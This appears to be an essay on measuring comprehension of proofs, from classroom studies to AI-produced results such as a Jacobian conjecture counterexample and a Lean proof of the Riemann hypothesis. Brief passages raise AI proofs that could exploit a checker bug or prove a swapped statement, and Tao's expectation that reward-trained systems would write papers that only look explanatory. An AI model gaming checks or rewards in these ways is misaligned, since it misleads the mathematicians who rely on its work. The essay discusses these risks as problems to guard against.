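If the tests measure comprehension, scores should rise when people read more carefully. *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension* (Hodds, Alcock and Inglis, 2014) tested this with 76 mathematics undergraduates at Loughborough University. A randomly chosen half spent about 20 minutes on slides that taught them to explain each line of a proof to themselves by asking why the author used an idea and how it connects to earlier lines. The others read about the history of right-angled triangles. Both groups then studied a proof that infinitely many primes leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, commenting aloud on each line. They answered 14 questions, two of each kind, with the proof still in front of them.

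The trained students averaged 18.2 points out of 28 and the others 14.2, a difference of almost one standard deviation. While reading, the trained students also gave an average of 11.5 real explanations, against 5.8 for the others. Students were randomly assigned to the training, so general ability is unlikely to account for the gap. However, the training slides gave students practice in explaining steps, which the test also required, so some of the gain may have been exam technique.

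A second experiment makes this less likely. It used multiple-choice questions, and the trained students still scored higher, 7.6 out of 10 against 5.6. Hodds and colleagues also tracked the eyes of these 28 students as they read the proof, before they saw any questions about it. The trained students' eyes rested longer on each spot and jumped between lines more often, which is also how mathematicians read.

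In the third experiment, 107 first-year students worked from a booklet for 15 minutes during an ordinary lecture. The gain was 0.41 standard deviations, much smaller than in the laboratory. Twenty days later, the gain was still 0.35 on a different proof, so the students had kept a way of reading and not just the content of one proof.

Hodds and colleagues also measured reliability by comparing scores on the two halves of each test. Reliability was 0.73 for the 14-question test and between 0.63 and 0.70 for two ten-question tests. They take the 0.73 to mean that around 45% of the variation in scores came from knowledge or skills other than comprehension. But general skill can also produce consistent scores, especially in these tests, where the proof stays in view and a quick student might do well by looking up each answer.

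Their analysis also suggested that the seven kinds of question mostly measure one thing, so a single total is reasonable. But a total can hide differences between kinds of question. Fuller, Weber and colleagues (2014) gave some students a proof arranged in levels, with the main ideas at the top and the details underneath. These students were better at choosing a good summary but somewhat worse at justifying steps, applying the method elsewhere and working with examples. Both findings can be true, because students who are good at one kind of question can tend to be good at the others even if a particular layout helps with one kind and hurts another.

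Hodds and colleagues describe earlier research in which students studied "e-Proofs", slides with arrows, highlighting and a recorded commentary on each line. These students retained less than students who spent the same time with the bare text, possibly because the commentary saved them from thinking up their own explanations. An AI system that explains any line on request could have the same effect. A test taken straight afterwards might miss this, so the tester would need to test people again some weeks later.

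### Comparing summaries in pairs

Summaries are hard to mark, and a multiple-choice question can only test whether the reader recognises a good one. *Comparative Judgment and Proof* (Davies, 2020) introduced comparative judgment to research on proof as another way to score summaries, in which judges compare them in pairs. People are bad at giving a piece of writing an absolute mark, but they are much more consistent at judging which of two pieces is better.

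In one study, Davies and two colleagues gave 143 students a proof that no list, even an infinite one, can contain every number between 0 and 1. The students had to summarise it in at most 40 words. Eleven judges, nearly all of them doctoral students in mathematics, each compared 143 pairs of summaries, typically taking about 22 seconds per pair. A statistical model then turned the 1,573 decisions into scores. If two summaries have scores a and b, the model's probability that a judge prefers the one with score a is

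exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b))

where exp(a) is the number e raised to the power a. Summaries with equal scores each win half the time. When the scores are one standard deviation apart, which was 1.69 in this study, the better summary wins about 84% of the time.

The judges largely agreed, even though they had no marking criteria. The researchers repeatedly split them into two random groups and scored the summaries separately for each group. The two sets of scores typically had a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The winning summaries tended to mention the supposedly complete list, the number the proof constructs to be missing from it, and the resulting contradiction. In Hamami and Morris's terms, the judges were rewarding people who had recovered the top of the tree.

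The same students also averaged 4.2 out of 12 on one of the 2017 multiple-choice tests, which is close to a floor effect because guessing would give about 3. Cronbach's alpha was only 0.53, although it had been above 0.7 with students in the United States, so a tester can't assume that a test validated with one group of readers will work with another.

Scores on the summaries had a correlation of only 0.28 with scores on the seven most consistent of the twelve questions. Noise in both measures lowers the correlation, but a standard correction raises it only to about 0.39. Summarising a proof may be partly a different skill from answering questions about it, or 40 words may be too few to show what a reader knows. Either way, the result is somewhat at odds with Davies's argument that proof comprehension is one-dimensional in early undergraduate mathematics.

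### When nobody can write the answer key

All of these tests relied on people who already understood the proof to write the questions, mark the answers or judge the summaries. As with the Scientific Understanding Benchmark, there may be no such person for a long proof that an AI system has just produced.

If the proof is formal, a computer can provide part of the answer key. Lean can show which earlier results a step depends on, which helps to mark questions about justification, and a program can check many worked examples. A computer can check only some answers to transfer questions. A reader who thinks the method extends to a new theorem can write out the adapted proof and submit it to the checker. If the reader says that the method doesn't extend, a counterexample like 21 can rule out one adaptation, but not all of them. A proof checker is little help with summaries or with questions about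 why the argument needs a certain step, though these come closest to what Poincaré's readers wanted to know.

Comparing summaries in pairs doesn't need an answer key, but it still depends on judges who understand the proof. The judges in the study had a short, standard proof beside them and enough mathematics to follow it. Judges who had all misread a new proof in the same way could agree just as well.

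An AI system could also write the questions. The University of Warwick's *SE-Coach* project already uses AI to question readers about each statement in a proof, though to train them. The project cites the results of Hodds and colleagues in support, but Hodds and colleagues used slides and a booklet, which involved no AI and gave students no feedback.

The main danger in testing readers with AI-generated questions is that the questions may cover the proof unevenly. A language model trained on many textbook discussions of the primes proof might generate many questions about whether N has to be prime, because textbooks often discuss this, and none about why line 4 holds. With a new proof, nobody would know which important question was missing. The problem gets worse if the same system has also explained the proof to the reader. The explanation and the test will probably concentrate on the same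 points, so the reader will score well even though much of the argument is untested.

A tester can limit this by deciding what the questions will cover before the AI system writes anything. The tester could require two questions of each kind, as in the first Loughborough experiment, and draw the steps for the local questions at random from the formal proof. A checklist like Bickerton and Sangwin's would do the same job. Using a second AI system that hasn't seen the explanation would also help. These precautions spread the questions more evenly over the proof, but someone still has to decide whether an answer about the main idea is right.

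An AI-written proof may not have a plan to reconstruct. Hamami and Morris discuss a short proof by NaturalProver, a language model from 2022, and suggest that people can read such a proof as if a rational planner had written it. They say the same about human proofs found partly by luck. Some of Euler's and Gauss's arguments in number theory anticipated ideas from group theory, and later mathematicians could find plans for them that Euler and Gauss could not have had in mind. Readers of an AI-written proof therefore need a plan that makes sense of the proof, but don't have to guess what the machine was doing, and two readers could pass the test with different plans.

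They read AI proofs this way because the output of language models looks so human. That reason doesn't extend easily to every machine proof. Avigad mentions programs that solve logical problems and produce proofs that can take up terabytes. Perhaps somebody could find a plan for one of these proofs, but a reader who didn't find one would not necessarily be missing anything.

Even when a long proof has a plan, 14 questions leave most of it untested. Fourteen may be plenty for a one-page proof, but for a 200-page proof they amount to about one question every 14 pages. A more practical test might first ask what the main lemmas are and why the proof needs each of them, then examine the proofs of a few lemmas in detail. Many readers will know the proof of one main lemma thoroughly and rely on the proof checker for the rest. Reporting which part they know would be more useful than averaging everything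 into a middling score.

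## The Jacobian counterexample: easy to check, explained afterwards

Some AI results are short enough for one person to check completely, which few people can do with a 200-page proof. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which appeared in July 2026, consists of three polynomials and a calculation. Mathematicians published explanations of it over the following days and weeks, so we can compare what a reader could do with and without an explanation.

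### The conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, where each entry is a polynomial in the inputs. For example, (x, y) ↦ (x + y², y) sends (1, 2) to (5, 2). This map is easy to undo because the second output is y, and subtracting its square from the first output gives x. So the inverse, (u, v) ↦ (u − v², v), is also a polynomial map.

The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches or squashes the space around each point. For a map with two outputs, f and g, it is

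(∂f/∂x)(∂g/∂y) − (∂f/∂y)(∂g/∂x)

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when x changes and y stays fixed. In the example this is 1·1 − 2y·0 = 1 at every point. The map (x, y) ↦ (x², y) behaves differently. Its determinant is 2x, which is zero wherever x = 0, and the map folds the plane along that line. Both (1, 0) and (−1, 0) land on (1, 0), so nothing can undo it.

Any polynomial map with a polynomial inverse has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant. The Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller posed in 1939, is the reverse claim that every polynomial map with a nonzero constant determinant has a polynomial inverse. The inputs can be complex numbers. Terence Tao's blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) describes the conjecture as the claim that local invertibility implies global invertibility. A nonzero determinant guarantees that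 the map sends distinct points to different places if they are close enough together, and the conjecture extends this to points that are far apart.

### Checking the counterexample

On 19 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X that the conjecture was false, in a post that Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* quotes in its headline. He had used the company's model Claude Fable 5 to find this map from (x, y, z) to (a, b, c):

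a = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

b = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

c = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

A reader has to confirm two things. One is that different points land on the same place. At (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, so

a = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4

b = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0

c = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The map also sends the points (0, 0, −1/4) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0), so it has no inverse. The reader must also work out nine rates of change and combine them into the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. This is tedious by hand, but a computer algebra program does it at once. By 21 July, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz had also verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker like Lean (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

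A student who has done all this no longer has to take anyone's word for the result, but has still learned almost nothing about why it holds. The determinant could have been a polynomial of degree 18, and every coefficient except the constant term had to cancel. Tao counts 1,299 of these cancellations. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so even three of them give far fewer coefficients to adjust than conditions to meet, and Tao says the map looks like a "massive miracle".

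His count contains a small error, since his formula for it gives 1,329. Like the changed sign in the two-squares formula, this error would make a poor fault-detection question, because anyone with a calculator can catch it.

### Three ways to split a cubic

Tao retells an explanation that others had already found, using as little advanced geometry as he can. It begins with multiplying polynomials. Take the cubic

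s²t − t³/4 = t(s − t/2)(s + t/2)

and write it as a linear polynomial times a quadratic one. There are three ways to do this, depending on which factor you keep as the linear one. Multiplication therefore sends three different pairs to the same cubic.

In Tao's construction, each point of three-dimensional space stands for a pair like this, and the map multiplies the pair and reads off the coefficients of the product. Converting Alpöge's three points into pairs gives exactly the three ways to split this cubic:

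| Point | Linear polynomial | Quadratic polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | t(s + t/2) |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −(s + t/2) | −t(s − t/2) |

The picture also shows why the map never sends two nearby points to the same output. If you change a pair slightly, the roots of its cubic move slightly, so you can still tell which root came from the linear polynomial, as long as that root is separate from the other two. For the pair as + bt and cs² + dst + et², the resultant a²e − abd + b²c is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root, and Tao requires it to equal 1. This condition also rules out doubling one polynomial and halving the other to get a different pair with the same product.

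The pair has five coefficients, and the condition on the resultant leaves four dimensions. Tao gets down to three by setting ad + bc, the coefficient of s²t in the product, equal to 1. He then needs the remaining set of pairs to be a copy of ordinary three-dimensional space, with polynomial formulas for converting in both directions. For each nonzero value of a, the two equations determine d and e from b and c, leaving b and c free. When a = 0, the equations reduce to b²c = 1 and bc = 1, which force b = c = 1 and leave d and e free. So each value of a gives a copy of a plane, and Tao finds coordinates that join these planes smoothly. Writing the multiplication in those coordinates gives Alpöge's map, up to rescaling.

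A mathematician could have found the map this way, by starting from an operation known to be three-to-one and looking for a slice of it that is a copy of ordinary space. But one step still looks like luck, because there are three kinds of slice, up to a change of variables, and only this kind works. Tao verifies this by calculation and says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it. His account is a big improvement, since it replaces more than a thousand unexplained cancellations with a single unexplained coincidence.

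### What a reader can now predict

The explanation makes some questions easy that are hard to answer from the formula. Suppose a tester asks whether there is a place where exactly two points land. Each place (p, q, r) corresponds to the cubic

(r/2)s³ + s²t + (q/2)st² + pt³

and each point landing there corresponds to a root that can be split off from the other two. If the roots are all different, there are three such points. If two roots coincide, only the remaining root can be split off, so there is one. If all three coincide, there are none. So the answer is no. The cubic for (0, 0, 0) is s²t, so only one point lands there. The cubic for (1/27, 2/3, 2) is (s + t/3)³, so the map misses that place altogether. Someone who has only verified the determinant would need a fresh calculation for each of these.

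Other explanations let readers do different things. Van den Essen (2026), in *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, asks how someone could have found the map without AI. If a map has a polynomial inverse, none of its outputs can factorise, because the inverse turns each output back into a single variable. Alpöge's third output does factorise, as x(2 − 3xy − x²z), so a reader who knows this can see, without finding any colliding points, that the map has no polynomial inverse. Van den Essen starts from x + x²y + x³z as the third output, makes the other two linear in z, and takes the simplest option at each choice. This leads to Alpöge's map with the variables rescaled.

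A patient student could reproduce this route unaided, though van den Essen already knew the answer when he took it, and the idea of starting from a factorising output came from looking at Alpöge's map. His derivation also leaves out cubics. Readers of van den Essen would probably be better at rebuilding the map, and readers of Tao at counting the points it sends to a given point, so the choice of question could decide which group seems to understand the counterexample better.

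A symmetry of the map helps with fault detection. If you multiply x by k, y by 1/k and z by 1/k², then a, b and c are multiplied by 1/k², 1/k and k. *Graded Keller maps and the Jacobian Conjecture* (Shaska, 2026) studies maps with symmetries of this kind. A reader who knows the symmetry can see at once that x²z cannot be a term of c, because x²z stays the same while c is multiplied by k. This check would not catch a wrong coefficient. *Jacobian Conjecture* (Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen) adds two conditions that determine exactly which terms appear. It leaves the coefficients as an open problem, but Tao's construction produces them.

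### Changing the problem

Some what-if questions can be answered without an explanation of why the counterexample works. For example, the conjecture is also false in four dimensions, because you can add a fourth coordinate that the map leaves alone, which changes neither the determinant nor the collision. The same map doesn't work in an arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, because its determinant, −2, is zero there. *An Explicit Characteristic-2 Counterexample to the Separable Jacobian Conjecture* (Huq-Kuruvilla, 2026) gives a modified map that works, and a reader would need to know much more than the value of the determinant to come up with it.

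Alpöge's polynomials have degrees 7, 6 and 4. Asking whether a counterexample could have a maximum degree of three would mostly test knowledge of older theorems. Gao (2026), in *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, recounts that mathematicians had long known that the conjecture was true up to degree two, and that if it failed, it would fail for some map of degree three, perhaps with many more variables. A specialist could therefore have answered yes as soon as the determinant was checked. *Collision-Generated Compression for Homogeneous Keller Maps* (2026) cites an example in twelve variables.

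Asking for a family of further examples comes closer to testing understanding. Gao develops a geometric explanation by the mathematician David Speyer, in which the map comes from the tangent lines to a curve. Two tangents to a parabola pass through any point outside it, and for the curve behind Alpöge's map, there are usually three tangents through a point. Other curves give maps that typically send four, five or any larger number of points to one place. Gao extends the method to surfaces and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and proves that some of the resulting maps in four and five dimensions are not just lower-dimensional examples with extra coordinates. Steiner expected much the same of an explanatory proof, in which changing the central feature yields a series of new theorems.

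However, a mathematician named Gallagher published the infinite family on 20 July, the day after the announcement and before Tao's post on 21 July and Speyer's note on 23 July. So at least one person could generalise the map without either account. Gao discloses that Claude Fable 5 assisted with the proofs and the writing. Publishing a new counterexample is strong evidence that a person and an AI system together can apply the idea to a new case, but weaker evidence that the person could do so alone.

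An AI system may also be a bad examiner for a result this new. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post from two days after the announcement, describes asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample. Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample.

### Two dimensions

The conjecture is still open for maps with two variables, as *Parametrized Jacobian Problem over ℂⁿ and its Complete Resolution* (2026) confirmed in October. A reader who has understood Tao can at least try the obvious adaptation, which is to multiply two linear polynomials:

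(as + bt)(cs + dt) = acs² + (ad + bc)st + bdt²

The resultant condition is now ad − bc = 1, and fixing one coefficient of the product leaves a surface. If you fix ac at 1, a is never zero on the surface but takes many different values. A polynomial that is never zero on an ordinary plane of complex numbers must be constant, so this surface is not a copy of the plane. Fixing the middle coefficient at 1 instead fails to give a plane for the same reason, since it forces ad = 1.

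That rules out one construction, and Shaska rules out more by proving that no two-dimensional counterexample can have a scaling symmetry like the one in Alpöge's map. Van den Essen points out that his method can't start from x + x²y in two dimensions, because an older theorem by Magnus guarantees an inverse whenever one of the two outputs has prime degree. None of this shows that the conjecture is true in two dimensions, since a counterexample there might work in a completely different way.

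The best answer to "What happens in two dimensions?" is therefore "Nobody knows", so here too a tester would have to ask for reasons, such as why particular approaches fail. Confident wrong answers are more informative than that one. In one paper, Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues correctly explain the terms of the three-variable map but wrongly state that mathematicians have proved the two-variable case. They understood part of the map's structure but not how much of the conjecture had been settled.

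### Is there anything to understand?

One could object that there is nothing to understand in a counterexample beyond the calculation. The conjecture was a claim about every polynomial map, Alpöge's map disproves it, and anyone who has done the arithmetic has seen the whole proof. On this view, the determinant happens to be constant for no deeper reason.

The explanations are evidence against this. A winning lottery ticket doesn't help you find others, but the tangent lines led to maps in which any chosen number of points, from three upwards, land together. The cubics also give the number of points that land on any place you choose. The original calculation covered only one place, and showed only that at least three points land there.

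The objection is stronger when the question is why the conjecture is false, rather than why this map works. Gao answers that a constant determinant stops nearby points from merging but doesn't stop points from escaping to infinity. The cubics show how this happens. As two roots approach each other, the resultant would shrink towards zero, and keeping it at 1 means multiplying the linear polynomial by larger and larger numbers. The two points that belong to those roots therefore go to infinity instead of meeting, which is why the count drops straight from three to one. Nothing obvious rules out the same escape in two dimensions, but no one has found a map there that does it. So the possibility of escape explains how the conjecture could fail, but you still need a map and a calculation to know that it does.

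Someone who answers "Why is the conjecture false?" by writing down the three polynomials and checking them has given a complete proof and deserves full marks. To find out whether they understand the map, the marker has to ask another question, such as why the map never sends exactly two points to the same place.

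## The Riemann hypothesis proof of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, four months after the Jacobian counterexample, Levent Alpöge released a much bigger result, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude. It consists of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper. Reading it at a thousand lines a day would take about 47 years, whereas a person can check the counterexample's three polynomials in an afternoon.

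### What the hypothesis claims

The zeta function starts as a sum over the whole numbers:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Euler found that a product over the primes gives the same function:

ζ(s) = 1/(1 − 2⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 3⁻ˢ) × 1/(1 − 5⁻ˢ) × …

The sum settles on a value only when the real part of s is above 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every complex number except 1. The extended function has zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. It also has infinitely many others, and in 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that they all have real part 1/2. As Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the hypothesis gives the best possible bound on how far the count of primes can stray from its expected value.

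Each of these other zeros adds a fluctuation to the count of primes up to x. If the zero has real part β, the fluctuation grows roughly like x to the power β. When x is a trillion, x to the power β is about a million if β is 0.5 and about 16 million if β is 0.6.

Alpöge's proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which is the same claim about functions related to ζ called Dirichlet L-functions. Mathematicians use these functions to study primes in sequences, such as the primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4.

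### Four checks in a day

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London posted four questions to ask about any AI-generated Lean proof. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises them: does the code compile, does it prove the intended formal statement, does it do so without exploiting a bug in Lean, and does that formal statement mean the same as the ordinary one? On 21 November the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its main library of formal mathematics, answered yes to all four. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) expresses "full confidence" that the proof is correct.

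Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof. Compiling it requires a powerful computer but no knowledge of number theory, though the person running it has to know what could go wrong, such as an unproved assumption hidden in a file. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, scanned all 175,187 files for such assumptions. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

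Code that compiles might still prove a different statement from the intended one. Someone could change a definition deep in the library so that a theorem named "RiemannHypothesis" became trivial. To rule this out, the community wrote a separate file that states the hypothesis using Mathlib alone, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches that statement exactly. The people who ran this check had to understand why a matching name isn't enough, but not how the proof works.

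Lean itself might contain a bug. Several other checkers, written in different programming languages, also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. A few specialists in logic have to understand that guarantee, and everyone else relies on those specialists.

The length of the code is a poor guide to whether anyone understands the mathematics. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) mentions that Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in September. The proof ran to 13 million lines and took 11 days. By then, number theorists had been studying Andrew Wiles's proof for three decades.

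### The lines a person has to read

No program can confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. Leo de Moura, who created Lean, told a Stanford symposium in the spring that comparing formal statements with what people intend would remain a human activity, according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’* (2026). The statement is only about twenty lines long, according to Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines*, which works out what each clause does by removing it.

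Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis is that every complex zero of ζ has real part 1/2, with one clause excluding the negative even numbers and another excluding 1. Asking what happens without one of these clauses makes a good what-if question. Without the clause about negative even numbers, the statement is false, because ζ(−2) = 0 and −2 does not have real part 1/2.

The clause about 1 is harder. Mathematically, ζ has no value at 1, but every function in Lean has a value everywhere. Lean defines 1/0 as 0, which happens to make Mathlib's ζ(1) about −0.977. Because this isn't zero, removing the clause changes nothing. A number theorist who has never used Lean could easily get this wrong. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that put the formal statement into Mathlib. Loeffler's first version lacked the clause, and other mathematicians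 pointed out the trouble at 1. If Mathlib's ζ(1) had happened to be 0, that version could have been disproved in a few lines without settling the Riemann hypothesis itself.

Experts had gone over Mathlib's statement before. The release's own statements about L-functions are newer, so they deserve a closer look. One of them covers only zeros whose real part is strictly between 0 and 1, and a tester could ask what would happen if it also allowed real part 0. The simplest example is the L-function that leaves out the even numbers:

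1 + 1/3ˢ + 1/5ˢ + 1/7ˢ + … = (1 − 2⁻ˢ) ζ(s)

The first factor on the right is zero whenever 2ˢ = 1, which happens at s = 0, about 9.06i, about 18.13i and so on, all with real part 0. The looser statement would therefore be false.

Someone who can answer these questions understands what Alpöge and Claude proved, which is an achievement for a beginner, but may still know nothing about how they proved it. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026), a website that Claude Fable 5.2 wrote for general readers at a Yale scientist's request, has eight chapters, and only one is about the proof.

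### Guides, maps and a shorter proof

Rubinstein released a 164-page guide to the argument on 21 November and a 265-page version a day later. He wrote it with Claude and two other AI systems, in the style of classical number theory, and restricted it to the zeta function. He deduces the Riemann hypothesis from three statements. Two are estimates for Dirichlet characters, the repeating patterns of numbers that define L-functions, and he proves both from published theorems. The third is an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, which he calls (M). He reduces (M) to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright.

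Hamami and Morris describe a proof's plan as a tree. Rubinstein's guide supplies the top two levels of that tree and leaves thirteen branches undeveloped. It works through the simplest case in full, which is named after the lemniscate, a figure-of-eight curve. A tester who relies on a guide like this has to check that it follows the same argument as the code. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations doesn't correspond to the written proof.

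Other readers mapped the proof. Rubinstein links to a site by Bartosz Naskręcki that combines a record of who has checked what with a guide to the proof's route. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* shows visitors a dot moving between fields of mathematics as the proof proceeds. He also calculates the effective number of fields, which is 1 if every step lies in one field and N if the steps are spread evenly over N fields. Zador warns that he isn't a mathematician and that he generated the map automatically from text and code. A reader could use the map to decide which specialists to ask, but two proofs with the same spread of fields can differ greatly in how hard they are to follow.

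Volunteers also tried to shorten the code. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that the volunteers found the final argument makes up only 6.6% of it. The rest builds the tools the argument needs, many of them established theories that nobody had yet added to Mathlib. Deleting the code that the final theorems never used would have shortened it by only about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled.

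On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. Its compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. A second edition, written for readability, has about 300,000 lines and includes explanatory notes, whereas only one file in the original had any comments. The compact edition passed Rubinstein's checks the next day.

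Jay estimates that the shorter proof would fill just under 1,300 pages, assuming that 14.7 million lines of the original correspond to 250,000 pages. Alpöge gave the 250,000 figure in his announcement, but Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that he later called it a joke and that the true figure was about 60,000. Using 60,000 pages instead gives an estimate of about 310. Neither estimate is reliable, because a line written to be as short as possible probably contains more mathematics than a line of the original.

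The rewrite is strong evidence that a person or an AI understood what the argument needed, but it doesn't show how much of that understanding was Sernau's and how much was Claude's. Gao's new counterexamples present the same difficulty.

### How much of the proof a reader understands

The proof is too long for a person's understanding of it to be judged with a simple yes or no. The guides suggest testing separately whether the reader knows the outline, knows where the difficulty is, can prove a component, and can adapt the method.

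The outline begins with an older argument by Sergei Stepanov, who found a way to count the solutions of certain equations in a finite number system, where a counterpart of the Riemann hypothesis was already known to be true. He constructed a polynomial that has a repeated zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a fivefold zero at each solution, there are at most 20 solutions. The new proof adapts this idea to the ordinary whole numbers. A reader who can explain this and how Rubinstein's three ingredients fit together knows the outline.

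Some questions that seem to be about the outline test only older knowledge. Suppose a tester asks what would follow if the error in the count of primes grew like x to the power 0.6, instead of roughly the square root of x. No zero could then have a real part above 0.6, and because the nontrivial zeros are symmetric about 1/2, none of them could have a real part below 0.4. Any student of analytic number theory can work this out without having seen the outline.

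The difficult part is the repeated zeros. You can detect a polynomial's repeated zeros by differentiating. For example, (x − 2)² is zero at 2, and so is its derivative, 2(x − 2). Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the new proof uses a substitute obtained from a long chain of operations called theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. A reader who knows this can say which part of the argument is new, even if they couldn't carry out a theta lift.

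The difficult steps are harder to identify in AI-written proofs than in human-written ones because the text often doesn't indicate them. In the transcript of his Stanford symposium talk, *New Mathematical Workflows in the Age of AI*, Tao describes an AI solution to one of Paul Erdős's problems that proves a key lemma at length without mentioning that it is Mertens's theorem, a standard result that a human author would have cited. A tester could therefore give readers a list of lemmas and ask them to sort the standard ones from the new ones.

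To test understanding of a component, the tester could pick one of the thirteen hypotheses and ask the reader to prove it without the AI system or the code. If the reader writes the proof in Lean, a computer can mark it. The choice of hypothesis matters a lot, because somebody who can prove the two estimates for Dirichlet characters has learned mathematics that was in the literature before Alpöge started. The lemniscate case may be the best place to begin, because it is small and uses the new construction.

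The most demanding test is to ask the person to adapt the method. Alpöge expects the argument to extend to a still broader version of the Riemann hypothesis. A tester could ask which of the thirteen hypotheses would need a new proof for that version, and why, though there may not yet be anyone who can mark the answer.

These four abilities can't be ranked so that having one implies having those below it. A specialist in theta lifts might prove a component within weeks without understanding why Rubinstein's reduction works, and a good lecturer might explain the outline well without being able to prove any of it. A tester would do better to report a separate result for each ability than a single overall result.

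### A talk with questions

Mathematicians have a less formal criterion. At Stanford, Tao said the correct metric for a proof was "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", more than whether it had been generated or verified. He calls the work of preparing to do that proof digestion. It includes finding the main ideas, connecting them to earlier work, seeing how you could have come up with the proof, and working out what other questions it can answer.

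In July, Terence Tao described this work as part of a longer sequence at the International Congress of Mathematicians. According to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math*, people or machines first generate and verify a proof, then people evaluate and explain it. If other mathematicians value the result and want to use it, the community accepts it. In the last stage, canonicalisation, the result enters textbooks, where engineers and physicists will find it.

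The Riemann proof doesn't go through these stages in order. On the day of its release, Konstantin Kakaes wrote in Quanta that mathematicians would probably accept the proof before anyone understood it, as Torres reports. They can also use the theorem immediately. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if the generalised Riemann hypothesis holds. A programmer can now rely on that guarantee without knowing anything about theta lifts, but nobody can use the proof's method without an explanation.

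Mathematicians have digested other AI results about the zeta function faster than the November proof. An internal version of Claude had earlier proved that more than 67.25% of the nontrivial zeros lie on the line with real part 1/2, and three weeks after that result was announced, Lamzouri offered a talk about it to a general mathematical audience in Bonn. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have worked through an October proof of a weaker form of the hypothesis. On the day Alpöge released his proof, Tao ranked it the least digested of three new AI-assisted results, because the other two at least had something readable.

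On 1 December Jack Thorne spoke about the Riemann proof in Cambridge, and Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into the lecture theatre. So somebody could give a talk within eleven days. How much a talk shows about the speaker's understanding depends on the questions, because a speaker can prepare an account of the hypothesis, the release and the outline without being able to prove any component. The evidence is stronger if the speaker can answer a specialist who asks why a weaker version of one hypothesis used in the proof wouldn't be enough.

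Tao's criterion has a big advantage over a written test because the speaker can't learn the questions in advance, and a good audience will ask about the step that sounded vague. It also combines several criteria, since questioners ask for explanations, change the conditions and look for faults. Its weakness is that the verdict depends on the listener, as Barman and colleagues found in the test with a teacher, a student and a referee. An audience that doesn't know the proof may mistake a confident answer for a correct one. To make the talk into a proper test, somebody would have to record the questions, ask several speakers the same ones, and decide which answers were right once the mathematics was settled.

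Tao doubts that AI developers could train their systems to digest proofs by rewarding them for it. He expects such training to produce papers that look explanatory but stress the wrong points. A speaker who learned the proof from such a paper would probably give a smooth talk but get stuck on the questions.

Henry Cohn, a mathematician at MIT, writes about the work that comes after a proof in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (2026). Programmers use "technical debt" to mean the extra work they leave for later when they write code that runs but is hard to maintain. Cohn argues that nobody can absorb deep understanding passively, and that people have to question and reconstruct ideas themselves. If so, someone who has read all 265 pages of Rubinstein's guide may still have most of the work to do. A tester who agrees with Cohn should give little weight to whether people have read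 an explanation and a lot to what they can reconstruct.

Cohn's example of a failure is the work of a human mathematician, Shinichi Mochizuki, who published what he says is a proof of the abc conjecture, another famous problem in number theory. Other mathematicians haven't been able to understand it fully, and Cohn says that even if the proof is valid, it has not had the impact one would hope for. By contrast, everyone can be sure that the Riemann proof is correct, but Alpöge released it before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it, so no author could answer every question about it.

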